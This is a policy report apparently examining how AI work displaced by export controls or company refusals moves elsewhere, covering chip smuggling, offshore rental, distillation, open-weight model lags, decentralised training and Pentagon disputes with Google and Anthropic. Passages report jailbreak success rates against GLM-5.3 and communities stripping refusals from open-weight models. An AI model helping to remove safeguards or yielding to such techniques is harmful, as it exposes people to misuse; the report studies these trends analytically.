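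Many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster, so Epoch AI estimates that they supplied about 44,000 H100-equivalents. H20 sales had supplied about 220,000 H100-equivalents over at most 16 months, an average of at least 41,000 every three months. Smuggling could therefore have replaced about as much raw computing power as the H20 restriction removed, for much less money. The true leakage rate was probably lower, because smugglers were already bringing in chips before April.

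### Prosecutions and investigations

The Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, and no court has ruled on the allegations yet.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. A criminal investigation followed. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

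The Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A company that accounts for a large part of the alleged smuggling could therefore escape restrictions for diplomatic reasons, whatever investigators found.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies that keep digital records. These measures would help most with the first sale. Megaspeed's chips reached its Southeast Asian data centres through ordinary sales, and any diversion would have happened afterwards.

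### Rented chips in other countries

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company operates. A Chinese company therefore cannot lawfully avoid the controls by buying through a Singaporean subsidiary. The requirement became part of the broader Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025, so exporters asked whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance did not extend the requirement to new companies, although exporters who had assumed it no longer applied may have had to change their practice.

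Renting avoided this requirement because the Chinese company never owned the chips. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The practice was legal at the time. Two people with direct knowledge said it had grown steadily since the H20 restriction in April 2025, which is fairly direct evidence that the restriction moved work abroad.

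DeepSeek trained its models in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, and Huawei engineers were working at its headquarters to adapt Huawei's chips for AI. Other companies also had to do some work in China, such as customising models with Chinese clients' data, because they could not move private data out of the country.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips, and planned to bring the finished models back. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Malaysia's government was checking the reports. Tom's Hardware adds that the Chinese company had previously rented the servers through a Singaporean subsidiary. After Singapore tightened its controls, the data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia. This was jurisdiction hopping, but the engineers still worked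 for the same Chinese company.

The United States closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a large training run needs. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

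An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around controls on physical shipments.

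The United States had more control over rented chips than over smuggled ones, because a data centre operator that wants more American chips has a reason to identify its customers and turn some away, while a buyer of smuggled chips needs nothing more from the United States. A rule against renting may therefore push some developers towards smuggled chips, for which the American government has no records.

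The new rule seems to have had quick effects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to the newspaper's report that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of one Nvidia chip fell by 7 percent in less than a month. Computing power that Chinese developers give up could become cheaper for everybody else, much as a carbon tax makes fuel cheaper for untaxed firms.

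### How much of the lost computing power China recovered

The computing capacity that China rents abroad can be estimated only by subtraction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million through legal purchases and domestic production by the end of 2025, and another 660,000 through smuggling. That leaves roughly 0.9 million rented. But ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the rented amount could be close to zero or nearly 3 million.

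A leakage rate also requires an estimate of how much computing power the controls kept from China, which depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. ChinaTalk puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table keeps that total fixed and uses three different assumptions for China's share without controls. The lost computing power is that share minus the 1.2 million H100-equivalents China bought legally or made.

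| China's assumed share without controls | Computing power lost | Recovered through smuggling | Recovered through smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 million | 37% | 89% |
| 25% | 3.8 million | 17% | 42% |
| 35% | 5.8 million | 11% | 28% |

The highest leakage rates hold only if Chinese companies wanted just 15 percent of the world's AI chips, which seems low for the second-largest AI industry. If they wanted 25 percent, uncertainty about smuggling alone puts the rate anywhere from 8 to 42 percent. The last column also overstates leakage, because Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres partly to serve customers outside China and would have rented some capacity anyway. But the calculation treats all domestic production as if it would have happened without controls. If the controls led Chinese companies to buy Huawei chips, some of that production is leakage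 too.

The plausible range is therefore very wide. Chinese developers recovered a substantial share of what they lost to chip controls, but probably not most of it.

### Subsidiaries as customers of American laboratories

The export rules take account of a subsidiary's parent when the subsidiary buys chips, but generally not when it uses an AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military, but the list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own purchases. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which summarises the Financial Times investigation, stresses that the sales were legal.

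The laboratories have different rules on access by Chinese companies. OpenAI does not serve customers in China but accepts Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor their use. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and admits that geographical restrictions are easy to evade. Anthropic refuses service to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the companies' statements, reports that Anthropic finds its ban hard to enforce and had just begun blocking ways around it.

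OpenAI's approach has some merit as oversight. In June 2026 it suspended users connected to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and it informed the American government. But it acted only after the suspicious use, when the users already had the answers.

The leakage rate for this route cannot be calculated because neither OpenAI nor Google has published how much the subsidiaries used, and nobody knows how much of that use served the parent companies in China rather than ordinary business in Southeast Asia.

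### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's training without the chips that training required. If that company has banned the developer, the developer needs false accounts or an intermediary to query the company's stronger model.

In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes the letter. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked like busy ordinary customers. The count comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. It also excludes any accounts that Anthropic did not notice and any at other laboratories.

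In April 2026, a White House memorandum described distillation as a security problem. In July, after speculation that the Chinese company Moonshot had used American models to train its Kimi K3, the Treasury secretary announced an investigation into intellectual-property theft that could lead to sanctions. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported in September that three American security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

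Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's early success supports the second view. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, attributes much of DeepSeek's low cost to new methods for training and running its models more efficiently.

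Better safeguards at American laboratories now offer a partial test of how much distillation matters to developers such as Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. In the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, losing some access to American models has delayed Z.ai but not stopped its progress.

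Distillation has no leakage rate either, because nobody can convert 29 million exchanges into a share of a model's ability. How useful the answers are depends on the questions, the model that receives them and the computing power available to train it. Distillation probably helps most when a developer is short of chips, because it saves much of the experimentation that would otherwise need them. Chip controls may therefore have increased demand for distillation.

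### Evidence of a chip shortage in China

Satellite images offer some of the best evidence that the controls still limit Chinese developers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates how much power the computers could use from the size and number of rooftop cooling units, and which chips they would contain from Huawei's chip sales. On this basis, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

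The researchers looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But comparing the largest sites exaggerates the difference between the countries' developers if Chinese developers rent chips in Malaysia or have several medium-sized data centres.

James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026) describes an apparent counterexample, a site that Z.ai had reportedly built with 1 gigawatt of power and only Chinese chips, and had partly switched on. Cottier and Bye estimate that the four main buildings at Horinger can supply 286 megawatts to their computers, so Z.ai's site would be much larger if fully equipped. But it may have been mostly empty, or the report may have overstated its size. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak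 and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

Domestic production is too small to make up the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 unless Huawei can get foreign high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei had ten times as much smuggled memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. σ for Chinese chips in the leakage formula is therefore low.

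The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) goes further, saying that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that about a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. CFR may have started from a lower figure for Huawei or expected much faster growth at Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make.

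Chinese and American policy decisions make it harder to attribute the shortage to the controls alone. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed sales to resume. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Licensed exports could therefore cause American controls to fail even if smuggling stopped.

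Chinese developers also describe a chip shortage. Rhodium Group noted in early 2025 that DeepSeek had acknowledged that limited access to chips significantly impedes its work. People who spoke to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The new rules on foreign data centres could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027. These sources are anonymous, and a Chinese company that wants Washington to relax the rules has a reason to exaggerate the damage. If Moonshot's estimate is right, renting chips abroad has allowed it to release major models at least twice as often as it otherwise could.

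## Technical measurements: what open-weight and independent developers can build

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite their shortage of chips, so a chip count is only a rough guide to what a developer can build. Testing the finished models is more direct. Most researchers compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. This comparison leaves out closed models from smaller companies, but it covers open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

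How capable the resulting models are depends on who takes up the displaced work. A few well-funded companies match the leading American laboratories' public models two to eight months after release. Volunteers who train models together over the internet are much further behind. Thousands of people modify published models, and they can remove safeguards but rarely add much capability.

### How researchers measure the lag

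The lag is the time between when the first closed model reaches a given level of ability and when the first open-weight model does. Researchers have to choose which tests to use, how close counts as a match, and on which day to measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the publication of an open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The 64-day lag measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, while the 93-day lag measures how old the best openly available capability had become.

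By this method, several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was behind by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95 days. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, the best downloadable model would not change.

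Epoch AI measured the average lag between open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one. The same group had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has not been shrinking steadily.

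The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school examinations, which puts models and test questions on one scale. The chance p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro's results resembled those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

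Another approach measures the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR, an American research group, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

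| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own estimate, reported by Gordon | V4 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | several | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |

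### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far V4 Pro lags behind American models vary more than those for any other single model. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, and CAISI estimated eight.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro answered 96 or 97 percent of the questions correctly on three public sets of mathematics problems, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

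Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure is probably too low, partly because developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests and partly because leading laboratories don't always release their best models. CAISI could benefit from finding a long lag because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. But it chose its tests in advance. It also ran the weights on its own computers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

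Tests with clear right answers may also miss qualities that matter at work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model could reliably do the work to Epoch AI's standard, and that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly finds closed models more robust than open ones with the same scores.

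How Kimi K3 compared with leading American models depended on the task. In July 2026 it beat Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, in a public comparison of how well models build web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of a lead that American officials had put at six to twelve months. Within a week, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly behind at hacking.

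### The lag in hacking ability

Rules on frontier models mostly target particular dangers, so how far open-weight models lag in dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability. The lag is best measured in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated attack. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

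The institute warned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability it had just seen in two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 partly repeated it. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on about half.

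GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came closer. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore puts the lag at six to seven months as of October, by which time the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

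Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provides some outside support, reporting that in a controlled test the model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

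Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The restriction delayed public access to a similar ability by about half a year. How much defenders gained from the delay depends on how many of the flaws the software's owners fixed in that time.

All these measurements estimate how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model, but they can't establish when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. They also come from a period when the leading laboratories kept improving their models. Other developers learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes train on their models' outputs, so if a rule stopped the leading laboratories, their rivals might take longer to make the same progress.

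### The falling cost of a given ability

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each computing operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first takes C operations would take C / 6^t operations t years later.

The effect is easier to see in dollars. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and gets 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour from each, or 40 percent of the chip's peak. The last column also assumes that compute gets 25 percent cheaper every year.

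| Years later | Operations needed | Cost at constant chip prices | Cost if compute also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10^25 | $86 million | $86 million |
| 1 | 10^25 | $14 million | $11 million |
| 2 | about 1.7 × 10^24 | $2.4 million | $1.3 million |

Together, the two effects cut the cost eightfold a year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected costs to fall roughly tenfold within 12 months. These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data, failed runs and many experiments, so few groups with $2.4 million could build the model in the last row.

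By the same formula, a developer with one k-th of the leader's compute and the same methods should reach the leader's level after ln k / ln 6 years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, 6.8 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24. The formula predicts a delay of about 13 months, but by CAISI's comparison DeepSeek needed about eight and a half. DeepSeek may have caught up sooner because it had better methods than average or learned from American models' answers. The compute figures could also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels the one for GPT-5 speculative.

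Such figures may be unreliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A developer with less money can therefore copy an existing method cheaply without being able to discover the next one.

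### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its grip

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, used 10^26. The training compute needed for the capability in the table starts above the European threshold, falls to it after one year and is far below it after two. The capability is still just as dangerous, and many more developers can afford it.

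Epoch AI's estimate for V4 Pro is 3 percent below the European threshold, too close to tell which side the model is on. Its estimates for three slightly older Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, lie between 4 and 6 × 10^24. The Chinese companies may have had few chips, so these figures are not evidence that they were avoiding the rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, regardless of its compute. Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter most in practice, because officials need a quick way to decide which models to examine.

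Training also has more than one stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Caputo argued that legal thresholds would work only while pretraining was the main source of progress. GLM-5.3 fits his argument. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a page on the Italian site noze that quotes Z.ai's announcement, the model has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". An official who looked only at the size of the base would have seen no difference between the two models, although their hacking abilities differed considerably.

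Ball argues that, conversely, more ordinary companies cross a fixed threshold as budgets grow, including small ones that may not be able to comply. The same threshold can therefore catch harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

A definition based on the best current models has a different weakness, because a model that counts as frontier in April may no longer count by December even if its abilities haven't changed. The leading laboratories use the same efficiency gains with larger budgets, so the frontier rises while older abilities get cheaper. Epoch AI's general index had a top score of 169 in October 2026 and 174 in November, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

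### Training over the internet

Compute rules rest on the assumption that a big training run needs a big data centre, which officials can find. Decentralised training spreads the work across computers in many places that communicate over the internet.

The main obstacle is communication. Chips training one model must repeatedly combine their updates, normally after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, each participant must send about 40 gigabytes per exchange. That takes more than five minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

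Researchers reduced the network traffic between participants by letting each one train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results. Google DeepMind published this approach in 2023 as DiLoCo. The American company Prime Intellect used a version of it in late 2024 for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors trained on three continents. They exchanged results every 100 steps and used one byte per number instead of four, which together cut the traffic 400-fold.

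A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 4.8 × 10^23. It is among the largest decentralised runs so far, but by Epoch AI's estimates, V4 Pro took about 20 times as much compute and GPT-5 about 140 times as much. By the catch-up formula, a run the size of Covenant-72B would match GPT-5 about two and three-quarter years after GPT-5's release.

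*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, an Epoch AI article from December 2025, estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousand times less compute than frontier runs, and that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates the gap would close in about five years. Compute grew more slowly between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, at nearly fivefold a year, which would leave the gap roughly constant, but two runs are too few to establish a trend.

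Each participant usually needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Storing 72 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 144 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming computer's graphics card, and training needs more. Splitting one copy among several participants avoids this but increases the amount of data they must exchange. The longer participants work separately before combining their results, the less the model tends to improve with each computing operation. Organisers must also deal with computers that drop out and contributors who send faulty or malicious results.

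Some post-training is easier to spread across many computers. Participants can generate and check attempts at a problem independently and send back only the results. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model built from an open-weight Alibaba model. Volunteers are therefore more likely to improve a company's published model than to replace the company. A restricted firm that links a few of its own data centres with fast private lines would have a much easier job than either project.

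### Communities that alter published models

People who download a model's weights can change its behaviour with far less compute than was needed to train it. Many do this to adapt the model to a language or a profession. Others do it to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories of language models that people had altered to weaken their safeguards. In tests of 20 representative models, the altered versions complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19 percent for the originals. Size made no clear difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. More than half of the models came in a format suited to ordinary computers.

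Like the encryption surveys, a repository count includes products that nobody uses, and one altered model may appear many times in different formats. Downloads are better evidence of use, and the top 5 percent of providers accounted for more than 60 percent of them. This concentration could make it easier for a hosting site to act against the most popular versions.

Government testers usually measure safeguards only by trying different requests. CAISI therefore describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove its refusals. An open-weight model that refuses harmful requests may be safer for ordinary users without being any safer in the hands of someone determined to misuse it.

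Image generators were an early test of whether developers could prevent this by leaving material out of the training data. The British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon adapted it to make sexual images. That November, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Users complained that the new version was worse, and many kept using and altering version 1.5. Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, because the first filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people.

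Filtering training data is harder to undo than a trained refusal because a model can't easily reproduce what it never learned. Filtering changed little here because the older weights were still available. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) later found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants about 15 million times since late 2022.

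None of these communities built a frontier model. Their work raises r in the backfire condition, but not the leakage rate for development. The distinction between altering a model and developing one weakens as post-training adds more ability. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by modifying its own earlier model, and an outsider with enough money could have started from the same published weights.

Most people who alter models don't have that kind of money and depend on companies to publish better ones. Those companies may not always be able to afford to do so. Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later.

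## Case reports: military AI work refused by one company and taken up by others

AI companies also restrict their own work, and a customer they turn away can look for another supplier. The two best-documented refusals both involved the US Defense Department and affected Project Maven, which the department started in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video.

### Google and Project Maven

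Google supplied some of Maven's image recognition. After the news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The press reported that the contract was worth between $9 million and $15 million, though staff discussed in internal emails that it could grow to $250 million a year.

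Six days after the announcement, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

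Business Insider reported in December 2019 that the data analytics company Palantir had taken over Google's work on Maven. Google had given the Pentagon nine months' notice, and there is no public evidence of a gap in the work. Nobody has published a comparison of the image recognition before and after the change, so the effect on its quality is unknown.

The project then grew far beyond what Google had refused. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Army raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By 2026 Maven was suggesting and ranking targets for American forces in Iran, according to Capital Brief, an Australian business news site. Google's withdrawal probably did not cause this growth, since the Pentagon wanted the system anyway and Palantir was already a defence contractor. But the withdrawal did not prevent the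 use of AI in targeting, which many of the protesting employees had feared.

Google's competitors Amazon and Microsoft did not adopt its limits, and both said in October 2018 that they would keep selling technology to the military. Google later reversed its decision on military work, as Kris notes. In 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. Google did not say that its refusal had been futile, but a company has less reason to refuse work that its competitors are doing anyway.

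### Anthropic's two limits

Claude reached Maven through Palantir. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the dispute that followed. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Google, OpenAI and xAI were in the same pilot programme but not yet on classified systems. Anthropic was already on them because it had integrated its technology with Palantir's, which the government had approved for classified work.

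In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two bans. One was on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. The other was on mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought AI had made possible in ways that existing law did not address. The department was pressing four leading laboratories for the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

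On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Compulsion would not have moved the work to another company, because Anthropic would have done it on the government's terms.

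Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 6 March the department ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government's motive is unusually clear for a displacement case, because an appeals court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) identifies Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as what prompted the decision.

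The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree. None of these rulings would force the Pentagon to keep using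 Claude.

### Seven months to replace Claude

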